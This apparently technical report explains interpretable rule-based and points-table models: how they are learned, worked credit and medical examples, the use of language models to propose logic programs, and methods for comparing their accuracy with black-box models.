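# Where fully symbolic learned models are used, and whether regulators could require them

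## What a fully symbolic learned model is, and what counts as deployment

A fully symbolic learned model is a decision procedure that a computer has derived from past cases and that a person can read in full. It may be a few if-then rules, a small decision tree, a logic program, a table of points or a short formula. The written rules are the whole model, so anyone who has them and the facts of a case can work out the result by hand. Most machine learning in current use instead produces models that are too large or complex for a person to follow from input to output, such as neural networks and collections of several hundred decision trees. These are usually called black boxes.

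### One loan application, decided three ways

For a competition in 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's house. Each came with a record of whether the borrower later fell 90 days behind. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, ran a rule-learning algorithm on these records and obtained two rules for approval. With the default written out, they make a list of three lines:

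1. Approve if revolving debt (mostly credit cards) is at most 60 percent of the credit limit, more than 85 percent of the applicant's credit agreements have never been delinquent, the average account is more than 48 months old, and the last 12 months show no delinquency.
2. Otherwise, approve if revolving debt is at most 40 percent of the limit and the last 24 months show no credit inquiry.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

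Suppose an applicant owes half of her limit, has never lapsed on 90 percent of her agreements, has had no delinquency in the past year, and has accounts that average 30 months old. The lender refuses her because she fails line 1 on the age of her accounts and line 2 on her debt, and for no other reason. She can also see that the result would change if her accounts were older, or if she had less debt and two years free of inquiries. The rules give the right answer for 71 percent of the records.

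In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) used the same applications to build an additive model, which sums one learned curve per input. One of its 23 inputs is an external risk estimate, a ready-made credit rating. A rating of 33 adds 1.799 points of risk, and a rating of 81 or above subtracts 1.094. The model sums such points within ten groups of related inputs, turns each group's total into a probability of default, and combines the ten probabilities into a final one. It gives one demonstration applicant a 95.2 percent risk of default. Past delinquency contributes 1.973 points and the age of the accounts 1.947. A reader can check every number, but a refusal depends on the combined points rather than on any single line.

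The black-box example uses a different set of loans. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained four tree ensembles and a neural network on a public set of 32,581 consumer loan applications, and used a second small network to merge their outputs. Nobody can read that model, so they added post-hoc explanations, which are approximate accounts that a separate method produces after training. They used two common methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the model's output among the inputs, giving each its average contribution when the inputs are added in many different orders. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs on slightly altered copies of the case. One applicant, aged 34 with an income of $92,000, asked for $92,000 to start a venture, and the model estimated a 94 percent risk of default. According to the combined explanation, the size of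 the loan raised the risk most, while the applicant's age, income and purpose slightly lowered it. A small language model then turned these figures into a paragraph for the loan officer, which attributed the risk to age, income and purpose and left out the size of the loan.

This is one audited case, and a stronger language model would probably have copied the signs correctly. But the explanation methods would still disagree. Across applicants, SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but not on their order, and the input that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. Even with a single method, the reason given can depend on the comparison group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulation in which the same model refused an applicant, who was then compared with two different groups. The leading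 reason for the refusal was a recent delinquency when the group was a broad sample of people who had just passed, but card debt when it was passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more alike.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched it everywhere would itself be the model and make the black box unnecessary. This holds for explanations that imitate the model, but it is too strong for a method such as Sudjianto and Burakov's, which can divide one score difference exactly and still tell the applicant little about how the model would treat a different record.

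People concerned with AI safety want readable models for what an engineer can do with a procedure of that size. She can inspect it and notice what is missing. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions: it ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. She can edit it. Hind and colleagues moved the learned thresholds to nearby round numbers, and with rules this short anyone can list the applicants whose result such a change would flip. And she can prove that it has some property. Chen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a better value on certain inputs could never raise the predicted risk. For an input *x* of that kind they set thresholds θ₁ < θ₂ < … and defined its points as

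f(x) = β₀ + β₁·[x < θ₁] + β₂·[x < θ₂] + …,

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. If training keeps β₁, β₂ and the rest at zero or above, then raising *x* can only switch brackets off, and *f* can only fall or stay level. The proof takes two lines and covers every future applicant. It also concerns an additive model, so provable behaviour is not a privilege of if-then rules.

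### The strict and the broad sense

In the strict sense, a symbolic model decides each case using only conditions. A decision tree tests one condition at each fork. A rule list checks rules in order, often with several conditions in each, and stops at the first rule that holds. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called the falling rule list, in which the predicted risk drops from each rule to the next, so a doctor can find the highest-risk patients in the first few rules. An automaton is a set of named states with rules for moving between them.

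Logic programs add variables, which let them express relations between objects. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) gives an example with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. Given each person's job and whether they enjoy Lego, the learner returns one rule: *A* is happy if *A* is a Lego builder and *A* enjoys Lego. The same method can learn a definition of grandparent from facts about who is whose mother or father. A table with one row per person expresses such relations badly.

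The broad sense adds points tables, pricing tables and short formulas, which are just as easy to inspect but produce their results by arithmetic. A conventional credit scorecard sorts each characteristic into categories and gives every category a fixed number of points. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, an applicant who uses 85 percent of her card limit gets the same points for it whether her credit history is fifteen years old and spotless or two years old with recent missed payments. A rule can make high card use matter only when the credit history is short, but a plain scorecard can't do this unless its builder adds a combined category by hand. Insurance pricing tables have the same structure but usually multiply instead of add, so the price is a base price times one factor for age, another for district, and so on.

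Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) draw the line elsewhere in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, separating models that a person can follow as a whole from those that can only be inspected part by part. They put trees and learned formulas in the first group, and linear and additive models in the second. For anyone drafting a regulation, the line between conditions and arithmetic matters more in practice, because a law that required "rules" in the strict sense would forbid the ordinary credit scorecard.

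Additive models fall outside both senses, though the difference is one of degree. Chen and colleagues describe the single-layer version of their model as simply a large scoring model. It would be a scorecard if it had only a handful of lines, but it has 23 inputs, most of them divided into several steps, so people look at the curves and leave the adding to a computer.

### Learned, hand-written and machine-drafted rules

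Readable rules can originate in three ways, and you can seldom tell which from the finished text. Rudin prints a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS searched the possible lists and proved this one the best available trade-off between errors and length on records from Broward County, Florida, though it reads like a police officer's rule of thumb. COMPAS was about as accurate on the same county's data, but experts designed it without any standard learning algorithm. It draws on more than 130 factors, and Rudin calls it a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Going by its documentation, it would be readable if the company published it.

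Hand-written rules are much older than learned ones. Rudin traces points tables back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave parole candidates points for traits such as being a "ne'er do well". She traces expert systems, which are programs of rules that specialists dictate, back to the 1970s. Physicians have written hundreds of scoring systems. There is also a large body of such work in tax law. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) lists a project that encodes the French tax code, another for Canadian policy proposals, and the software behind American tax returns. These examples show that institutions can run on explicit rules, but they are not evidence that an algorithm can find good rules in data, so the success of famous expert systems shouldn't be credited to learned models.

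The third origin, a recent one, is a language model, which can read a statute or a policy and draft the rules. A test set exposes errors in a learned rule because they are wrong predictions on new cases, whereas a drafted rule is wrong when it departs from the text. In the trial described in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the language model sometimes called a function that did not exist, which was harmless because the program failed to run. In other attempts the program ran and looked plausible but computed the wrong thing, which only well-chosen test cases revealed. That language model dates from January 2024, and current ones do better, but somebody still has to check the result against the source. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) divides that check into six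 questions, including whether the rules cover the whole passage and whether each one is well formed and means what the law means.

A model can also be partly written by people and partly learned from data. For a second test, about which employees were likely to quit, Hind and colleagues used 26 rules that a manager with 17 years' experience had written and a learning algorithm had then improved. With such a model, it helps to ask whether the data determined the rules' conditions, only their thresholds, or nothing.

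### Where the named facts come from

Rules work on named facts, such as "no delinquency in the last 12 months". The input boundary is the point where a person or program turns raw data, such as scans, recordings, letters or protein sequences, into these facts. That person or program can be as opaque as any neural network.

The 2HELPS2B score estimates an intensive care patient's risk of a seizure from six items, and a nurse could total it in seconds. According to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, one item is the patient's history of seizures and the other five are patterns in the electroencephalogram, the recording of the brain's electrical activity. A trained person has to judge from the recording whether each pattern is present. If a neural network does this instead, the rule that turns the six items into a risk estimate is still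 symbolic, but five of its inputs come from a black box.

Inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning that learns logic programs from examples and background facts, has the same limit during training. Cropper and Dumančić write that most of its systems need data in perfect symbolic form, so learning addition from pictures of handwritten digits would first require training a neural network to recognise the digits. The problem also arises with text. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) describes an earlier system in which a language model turns sentences into facts and a hand-written logic program reasons over them. An auditor can check the program's reasoning, but not how the language model turned the sentences into facts.

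In tabular data too, an input can be the result of an earlier assessment that the model's rules don't explain. The external risk estimate in the home equity data is the output of another scoring model, and Hind and colleagues removed it before learning their rules because it made the explanations more opaque. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the lender's internal loan grade already reflects the applicant's past defaults, so the explanations of their black box rank past default only sixteenth of seventeen inputs. A rule that began "if the grade is D or worse" would hide the influence of past defaults in the same way.

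Clerical errors are also less likely with short models. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, the chance of at least one mistake is about 73 percent (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) in a form with 130 entries and about 6 percent in a form with six.

### Published, piloted, deployed

A model is published when its makers have tested it on recorded cases and described the result. It is piloted when an organisation tries it on live cases for a limited time or in a limited place. It is deployed when it is in routine use on real cases and its output makes or informs a decision. The highest level is deployment with legal force, where a law or a regulator binds people to the output, as when an insurer must charge the price its filed table yields.

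Much of the praise for learned rules concerns the lowest step. IBM's entry to the FICO competition was a set of two rules with three conditions each. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, report that it took first place with 72 percent accuracy, against about 74 for the best model of any kind. The judges gave data scientists the explanations and scored how accurately and quickly they could predict the model's output. The result is good evidence that the rules were readable, but no lender used them to grant or refuse a loan. Arya and colleagues also describe a small decision tree that they trained for a chip manufacturer with help from a neural network. The tree showed engineers which pressures and acid concentrations mattered, and by controlling some of them more tightly they raised the number of good wafers by 1.3 percent. Because the engineers acted on what they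 had learned from the tree, this falls short of deployment unless the tree also went on to judge wafers day by day. Logic programs are even further from deployment. Cropper and Dumančić repeat a 2012 estimate that researchers had built over 100 systems for learning them since 1991, of which less than a handful were of practical use even to other researchers.

### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. It means little unless compared with the accuracy of always giving the same answer. In Pratama and Tseng's data, 22 percent of borrowers defaulted, so always predicting repayment is 78 percent accurate. In the home equity data, about half defaulted, so the three-line list's 71 percent accuracy is about 20 percentage points better than always giving the same answer.

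AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. It is the share of all possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer in which the model gave the defaulter the higher risk. For example, if two defaulters received risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three repayers received 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs. The defaulter at 0.9 outranks all three repayers and the one at 0.4 outranks two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

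Ties matter for rules because a yes-or-no answer puts everybody into two groups, and everyone within a group is tied. On data split evenly between defaulters and repayers, a yes-or-no model's AUC equals its accuracy. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.711 but an AUC of only 0.621 for a learned rule set on the home equity loans, against 0.738 and 0.806 for their own model. Since the data are split almost evenly, the 0.621 must partly reflect how they turned the rules into scores, and it is a poor measure of how well the rules predict. AUC can also make a model look better than it is. Pratama and Tseng's black box beat a single random forest (a large set of averaged trees) by 0.014 in AUC, but at the cut-offs they chose for actual decisions, it caught six more defaults out of 1,422 and turned away four fewer good applicants.

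A model is calibrated if its stated risks match actual outcomes, so that about 20 percent of the people it assigns a 20 percent risk default. Calibration is independent of ranking. Halving every predicted risk makes each figure wrong but leaves the AUC unchanged. Pratama and Tseng's model had an AUC of 0.954 but failed their own calibration test, with an average error of 0.117 against a limit of 0.05. In a rule list that states risks, each line normally gives the share of training cases on that line that turned out badly, so an auditor can check calibration by comparing that share with the share among new cases.

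## Choosing a rule learner and training it

The right learning algorithm depends mostly on how the records are structured and what the user wants from the model. The following five questions, asked in order, are enough to choose one in most cases.

1. Does the answer depend on how objects are connected, like atoms in a molecule, relatives in a family or companies that own one another? Use inductive logic programming. The same methods can learn what an action changes, which planning programs need to know.
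2. Is the outcome a quantity that probably follows a short equation? Use symbolic regression, which searches for formulas.
3. Does each record need several labels from a large catalogue? Use association rules. Each one attaches a label to a combination of attributes that nearly always occurs with it, as in the protein database UniProt.
4. Does the user need a probability instead of a verdict? Learn a points table.
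5. Is it a yes-or-no question about a flat table with one row per case? Learn a rule list or a sparse tree, meaning a tree with few leaves (end points).

For a rule list or a tree, it is usually worth running a fast greedy learner first and then a provably optimal one. The greedy run soon shows whether the data contain any usable rules, and comparing it with the optimal run shows how much accuracy the greedy learner lost.

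### Greedy covering

A greedy learner builds a model one rule at a time and takes whichever step looks best at the moment. The standard example is RIPPER, which Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, built by repairing an earlier algorithm called IREP. It learns rules for one outcome, say default, and treats everything the rules miss as the other outcome. Each rule takes four steps:

1. Split the remaining cases at random, two thirds for growing the rule and one third for pruning it.
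2. Start with an empty rule, which covers every case, and keep adding the condition with the highest gain until the rule covers no repayers in the growing part.
3. Delete conditions from the end of the rule for as long as this raises (p − n)/(p + n), where p and n are the defaulters and repayers it covers in the pruning part.
4. Keep the rule, remove all the cases it covers, and start again.

The gain in step 2 comes from FOIL, the program that Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, wrote to extend this kind of learning from tables to linked objects. If a rule covers p₀ defaulters and n₀ repayers before a condition is added, and p₁ and n₁ after it, then

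gain = p₁ · [log₂(p₁/(p₁+n₁)) − log₂(p₀/(p₀+n₀))].

The formula favours conditions that are both accurate and broad. Suppose a rule covers 40 defaulters and 60 repayers. Adding a condition that leaves 30 defaulters and 10 repayers has a gain of 27.2, while adding one that leaves 5 defaulters and no repayers has a gain of only 6.6.

Details like the pruning formula matter more than they seem to. IREP in effect scored a rule by subtracting the number of repayers it covered from the number of defaulters, so it preferred a rule covering 2,000 defaulters and 1,000 repayers to one covering 1,000 and 1. Cohen's formula scores the same two rules 0.33 and 0.998. On one simple artificial concept, IREP's error stayed at 9.5 percent whether it had 100 error-free examples or 100,000.

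RIPPER counts the bits needed to write down its rules and the cases they get wrong, and stops adding rules when this total is more than 64 bits above the lowest so far. It then revisits each rule in turn, grows a replacement and an extended version, and keeps whichever of the three gives the lowest total. In Cohen's tests, RIPPER needed 61 minutes of computing time for 500,000 artificial cases in which a fifth of the labels were noise. By extrapolation, the leading rule learner of the time would have needed about 79 years.

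### Optimal lists and trees

However good its steps, a greedy learner can't tell its user whether a better list exists. CORELS can. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, gave every rule list a score to minimise:

score = error rate + λ × number of rules.

A person sets the constant λ (lambda), the penalty for each rule, measured in errors. Suppose the best one-rule list makes 20 errors on 100 cases and the best three-rule list makes 17.

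| | Errors | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 20 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 |
| Three rules | 17 | 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.20 | 0.17 + 0.06 = 0.23 |

The longer list is optimal at λ = 0.01 and the shorter one at λ = 0.02. The longer list's two extra rules prevent three errors per hundred cases, or 1.5 each, so the lists tie at λ = 0.015. Anyone who reports an "optimal" list should therefore also report λ.

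Checking every list is impractical, because 100 candidate conditions can form about 9 billion ordered lists of five. CORELS avoids checking most of them. The first matching rule decides each case, so adding rules at the end can't undo a mistake made by an earlier rule. Every list that begins with the same rules must therefore score at least the share of cases those rules misjudge, plus λ for each of those rules. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.20 at λ = 0.01, and a two-rule beginning already misjudges 19 of the 100 cases. Every list with that beginning will score at least 0.19 + 0.02 = 0.21, so CORELS discards them all.

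Other bounds cut the search further. A rule that decides less than a fraction λ of the cases can't belong to an optimal list, because it adds more to the penalty for length than it could remove in errors. At λ = 0.01 and 10,000 records, that excludes any rule that applies to fewer than 100 people. Where several partial lists contain the same conditions in different orders, the program needs to extend only the most accurate one. It keeps the remaining partial lists in a queue, and as *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out, the order of the queue affects the speed but not the final score. When the queue is empty, the best list found is provably optimal. On data with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of records, Angelino and colleagues' program usually found the optimal list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes.

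The list is proven optimal only for its score on the training data, and only among lists made from the candidate conditions that someone supplied. Angelino and colleagues also warn that the rules only predict. The rules don't show what would happen if a court or a lender changed its policy.

Trees are harder, because there are far more trees of a given depth than lists. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) develops an algorithm called GOSDT from the same ideas, with a penalty of λ per leaf. GOSDT treats each group of cases that could reach a fork as a separate problem. The best subtree for a group depends only on which cases are in it, so when two paths select the same people, such as "under 25, then no job" and "no job, then under 25", GOSDT solves that problem once. For each group, it keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best possible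 score. The first upper bound comes from giving the whole group one answer. The first lower bound comes from identical records with different outcomes, which no tree can separate. GOSDT drops a split when its lower bound is above another split's upper bound, and finishes when the two bounds for the full data set meet.

If the user stops GOSDT early, it reports the gap between the best tree's score and a lower bound on the score any tree could achieve. If the tree scores 0.20 and the bound is 0.18, the score could be lowered by at most 0.02, so the tree may be good enough. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) extends the method to trees that predict a number.

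### Points tables

Fitting an ordinary statistical model and rounding its weights makes a poor points table, and *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows why. Methods that keep the number of inputs small also shrink the remaining weights, which reduces accuracy even before rounding. Rounding then turns weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the strongest input counts no more than the third and half the inputs drop out.

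RiskSLIM instead searches the whole-number tables directly. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, turn a total of s points, including a fixed starting value, into a risk of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). They look for the table that minimises

average of −log(probability given to what actually happened) + C₀ × number of items,

with each item's points restricted to whole numbers, for example from −5 to 5. The first term punishes confident mistakes most, which pushes the stated risks towards the observed ones, and C₀ does the work of λ. Users can add requirements of their own, such as at most three age thresholds, or no mention of sex unless high blood pressure is also in the table. The 2HELPS2B seizure score came out of this method.

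The search replaces the curved first term with flat surfaces that touch it from below, finds the best whole-number table for this simpler problem, adds another surface at that point, and repeats. The plain version of this search can stall. In Ustun and Rudin's test on 50,000 artificial records with 20 inputs, it got stuck in its 86th round and was still far from the optimum after six hours. They then changed the program to add surfaces while it was still dividing up the space of tables, without solving each simpler problem completely. This version was within 10 percent of the optimum after nine minutes and had the best table after just under four hours.

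FasterRisk omits the proof to save time. It builds small sets of inputs by adding one input at a time, allowing fractional weights and keeping the ten best sets at each size. It then swaps single inputs in and out to collect other sets that fit almost as well. Finally, it tries about twenty multipliers on each set of weights before rounding, and adjusts the table that converts points into risk to match. The weights above, multiplied by 3, round to 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which preserves far more of the original than plain rounding does. The whole process takes minutes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the resulting tables ranked cases better than RiskSLIM's, partly because the multipliers allow many more tables and partly because RiskSLIM often ran out of time.

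### Formulas

Symbolic regression searches for an equation whose form is not specified in advance. The usual method starts with a population of random short formulas built from the inputs, constants and operations such as +, × and √. It scores each formula by its error plus a penalty for length, keeps the better ones, changes or recombines parts of them, and repeats this for many generations.

A learned formula needs testing outside the range of the data that produced it. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth and takes 1.88 years to orbit, while Jupiter is 5.203 times as far and takes 11.86. The formula "period = distance" gives Jupiter 5.2 years, and "period = distance²" gives it 27.1. Kepler's third law, "period = distance × √distance", gives 1.88 years for Mars and 11.87 for Jupiter. But if the data had contained only the Earth and Mars, a straight line would have fitted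 them perfectly and given Jupiter about 8 years. Because the search is random, a second run may well return a different formula.

### Logic programs

An older generation of logic program learners starts from a single example. Aleph follows the method of its predecessor Progol, which Cropper and Dumančić describe. It picks a positive example that no rule covers yet and writes the most specific rule that fits it, listing everything the background facts imply about that example. For a molecule, this rule would mention every atom and bond. Aleph then tries rules made from parts of this rule, shortest first, and checks them against the other examples. It keeps the best one, sets aside the positive examples that rule covers, and moves on to the next uncovered example.

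Popper, from *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020), works on whole programs. A general-purpose logic solver generates a candidate program, Popper tests it on all the examples, and each failure rules out a family of further candidates. In the following invented example, molecules m1 and m2 are active against some disease and m3 and m4 are not. m3 has a chlorine atom and a ring of carbon atoms, but at opposite ends.

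| Rule: a molecule is active if it contains | m1 (active) | m2 (active) | m3 (inactive) | m4 (inactive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a nitrogen atom | yes | no | no | no |
| a chlorine atom | yes | yes | yes | no |
| a chlorine atom bonded to a ring atom | yes | yes | no | no |

The nitrogen rule misses m2. Adding conditions could only make it cover less, so Popper discards every narrower version without testing it. The chlorine rule wrongly covers m3, and no broader rule could avoid that, so Popper discards all the broader ones, including any program that contains this rule among others. The last rule covers both active molecules and neither inactive one, and Popper returns it:

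active(M) :- atom(M,A), chlorine(A), bond(A,B), in_ring(B).

In words, M is active if it has a chlorine atom A bonded to an atom B in a ring. A flat table with columns for "has chlorine" and "has a ring" could not express this, because m3 would have a yes in both. Cropper and Dumančić quote a similar real rule, which an earlier system learned in 1992 from pairs of drugs. It uses the flexibility and other properties of the groups attached at particular positions to predict that one drug is more active than another.

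Popper tries small programs first, partly because a small program that fails rules out more of the other programs than a large one does (*Learning logic programs by explaining their failures*, 2021). It can also learn rules that refer to themselves, such as "an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor". Learners that start from the longest rule that fits one example have trouble with these.

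### Language models as a source of candidates

The number of candidate programs grows very quickly as background facts are added, so *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) replaces Popper's solver with a language model. The model reads the background facts and the examples and proposes three programs, and an interpreter for the logic language Prolog runs each one on every example. If all three fail, the model receives the best attempt, its error counts and some of the examples it got wrong, and tries again, for up to 20 rounds. Rules that cover some positive examples and no negative ones are kept while the model works on the rest.

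Popper and all three language models solved all 30 test problems, which included list-processing programs, the rules of games and robot strategies.

| Source of candidates | Average rounds | Average rounds with names hidden | Average seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper's solver | 6.8 | not applicable | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 |

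Hiding the names means replacing words such as "parent" with p1, p2 and so on, so that the model can't infer a rule from the vocabulary. The model still solved every problem, which is good evidence that it used the structure of the examples. It is weaker evidence that the problems were absent from the models' training data, because they come from Popper's own public collection and renaming leaves their structure intact. The problems also contained no wrong labels, so the result doesn't yet carry over to loan or hospital records.

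The language models were slower on average, but they did well where Popper's search was hard. One problem took Popper nearly 20 minutes, and every language model solved it in one or two rounds. They also needed less guidance, since Popper must be given limits on rule length and the number of variables. However, if Popper exhausts the candidates without success, no program within those limits fits the examples, whereas a language model can fail even when such a program exists.

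Testing also catches only the mistakes that the examples reveal. On one problem with no negative examples, GPT 5.4 Pro found a correct program but, when asked to simplify it, produced a wrong one that still passed every test. Popper's answer to the same problem relied on coincidences in the data.

*Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) gives the language model a smaller role. The model proposes rules, and a fixed procedure replaces the specific names with placeholders, leaving only each rule's structure. "A chlorine atom bonded to a ring atom" would become "an X linked to a Y". Metagol, an older symbolic learner, then searches for names that fit. The design is based on the observation that a model can get a rule's structure right even when it invents the content.

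Both designs produce an ordinary logic program. The language model is needed only during training and has no part in later decisions.

### What goes wrong

**Unstable rules.** Two very different models can fit the same data equally well. For example, Liu and colleagues show two points tables for estimating the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. FasterRisk learned both tables from the same records.

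| | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Sharply bounded margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiky margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
| AUC on new cases | 0.853 | 0.859 |

For a woman of 50 with an oval lesion and neither kind of margin, the first table gives a total of −2 and a risk of 22.8 percent, while the second gives 1 point and a risk of 34.6 percent. Her doctor could not detect this disagreement from either table alone. The standard check is to retrain the model on about twenty random resamples of the data and count how often each rule reappears and how many people's results change. The second count matters more, because two differently worded lists may give nearly everyone the same result. In the λ example above, the one-rule list would have won if the three-rule list had made two more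 errors. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find all the lists that come close to the best score, which lets an expert choose among them openly. RIPPER can produce different rules even from the same data, because it splits the cases at random. Weka's *JRip*, a free version of the program, has a setting for the random seed, and changing it a few times is the easiest test.

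**Noisy labels.** In its basic form, Popper accepts only a program that gets every example right. If a laboratory had mistakenly recorded m3 as active, Popper would have returned "contains a chlorine atom", which is wrong but fits all four labels. On larger datasets, the usual sign of fitting to errors is many long rules that each cover a handful of cases, or a rule count that keeps growing as records are added. RIPPER's pruning and the λ in CORELS and GOSDT guard against this by making the learner tolerate some errors. Later versions of Popper also handle noise, by weighing errors against the length of the program.

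**Searches that don't finish.** With a 15-minute limit, RiskSLIM could not complete a table of more than two items on the COMPAS data or more than one on the FICO home equity data, where many inputs overlap. It still returns the best table it has found, so the failure is easy to miss unless someone checks the remaining gap. A higher λ or fewer inputs will shrink the search. A black box can also help during training. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses a set of boosted trees to guess which parts of GOSDT's search it can skip. On the same two data sets, this reached a given accuracy faster than a commercial tree optimiser. The final tree is just as readable, but the proof now holds only if the guesses were right.

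**Poor cut points.** CORELS works on yes-or-no conditions, so somebody has to divide age into brackets before the search starts. The brackets 18 to 20 and 21 to 23 in its arrest list were chosen this way, and its proof of optimality doesn't show whether cutting at 19 or 22 would have been better. RIPPER considers every value that occurs in the data. Doing this for optimal trees takes a lot of computation, so some programs allow a cut only between neighbouring cases with different outcomes. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set on which this restriction lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 percent. If accuracy rises noticeably when the learner gets finer brackets, the original ones were too coarse.

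**Missing background facts.** Without the facts about which atoms are bonded, no rule could have told m1 from m3 if both contained chlorine, a ring and otherwise the same atoms. The learner would have found no rule, or memorised the examples one by one. Cropper and Dumančić say the field is often criticised for depending on hand-made background facts, because experts are expensive and too many irrelevant facts also harm learning. One response is predicate invention, in which the learner defines new concepts for itself. To learn how to drop the first four items of a list, for example, Metagol invents a step that drops two and applies it twice. It names the step "inv1", so a reader has to work out what it means. *ADVENT* (2026) uses a language model to invent concepts, and the model can give them meaningful names. An auditor should still read the definition, because a concept named "toxic group"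 may cover molecules that no chemist would call toxic.

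## Measuring how much accuracy the rules give up

A black box might still get many more cases right than a rule list that CORELS has proved optimal, because the proof doesn't compare the list with black boxes. The performance gap is the difference between the best symbolic model and the best model of any kind on the same data, measured in accuracy, money or harm. On ordinary tabular data, the gap ranges from zero to several percentage points, and a careless comparison can easily be wrong by that much.

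### Setting up the comparison

Both models need the same records, inputs and outcome to predict, so it isn't safe to compare scores from different papers. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, went through 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and often found different versions under the same name, with different columns or even different outcomes. If an analyst builds special columns for the rules, such as months since the last missed payment, the black box should get them too.

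Both models must also get a similar amount of tuning, the search for good settings such as λ or the depth of a tree. Billa and colleagues trace one disagreement between studies to a difference in tuning. The developers of IGANN, an additive model built from small neural networks, reported that it could beat the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns its curves through many small corrections. Billa and colleagues mostly found the reverse, and point out that the developers had switched off EBM's ability to combine pairs of inputs in their test. The effort put into a black box affects its score just as much. Erickson and colleagues tried up to 200 random settings for each model and then averaged several of the versions. Without the averaging, their three leading models would all have scored below the model in fourth place.

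The readable model needs a size limit set before the test, because a tree with a thousand leaves may match a black box's accuracy but be no easier to follow. Billa and colleagues capped their trees at six levels of questions, which still allows up to 64 leaves.

The right test cases depend on what the model will be used for. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces the BeyondArena benchmark, gives the example of two analysts with the same record of transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up, so she can test her model on a random sample of the record. Bob wants to stop new frauds, so he must train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A random sample would overstate the accuracy of a model that had learned patterns specific to one period. Most models used to make decisions about people are, like Bob's, applied to later cases. A model meant for hospitals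 that supplied no training data needs a stricter test, on hospitals whose patients were all left out of training. On two datasets with groups like these, splitting the records at random instead drastically changed the ranking of the models.

### A one-point gap on 1,000 cases

Suppose a black box gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no test cases right and a rule list gets 790. The two models disagree on 60 cases, and the black box is right on 35 of them and the rule list on 25. On the other 940, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't help determine which model is more accurate.

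If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the result departs from an even split:

(35 − 25)² / (35 + 25) = 100 / 60 = 1.67.

Two equally good models would produce a value this large about one time in five (p ≈ 0.2). The value is below the usual threshold of 3.84, which two such models would exceed one time in twenty, so the gap could be due to chance.

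That is not evidence that the models are equal. The standard error of the gap is √(60 − 10²/1000) / 1000, or 0.77 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval from 0.5 points in favour of the rules to 2.5 points against them. A lender who would accept a loss of up to 2 points can't yet conclude that the rules are good enough. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two accuracies as results from separate samples would give a standard error of 1.8 points and an interval more than twice as wide.

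With the same proportions on 10,000 cases, the disagreements would split 350 to 250 and the statistic would be 16.7, so chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. A tester needs about 4,700 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one-point gap at this rate of disagreement.

McNemar's test treats the two trained models as fixed. Different training records might have produced a better rule list or a worse black box, so a careful tester also retrains both on several splits of the data and compares them within each split.

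### From errors to money or harm

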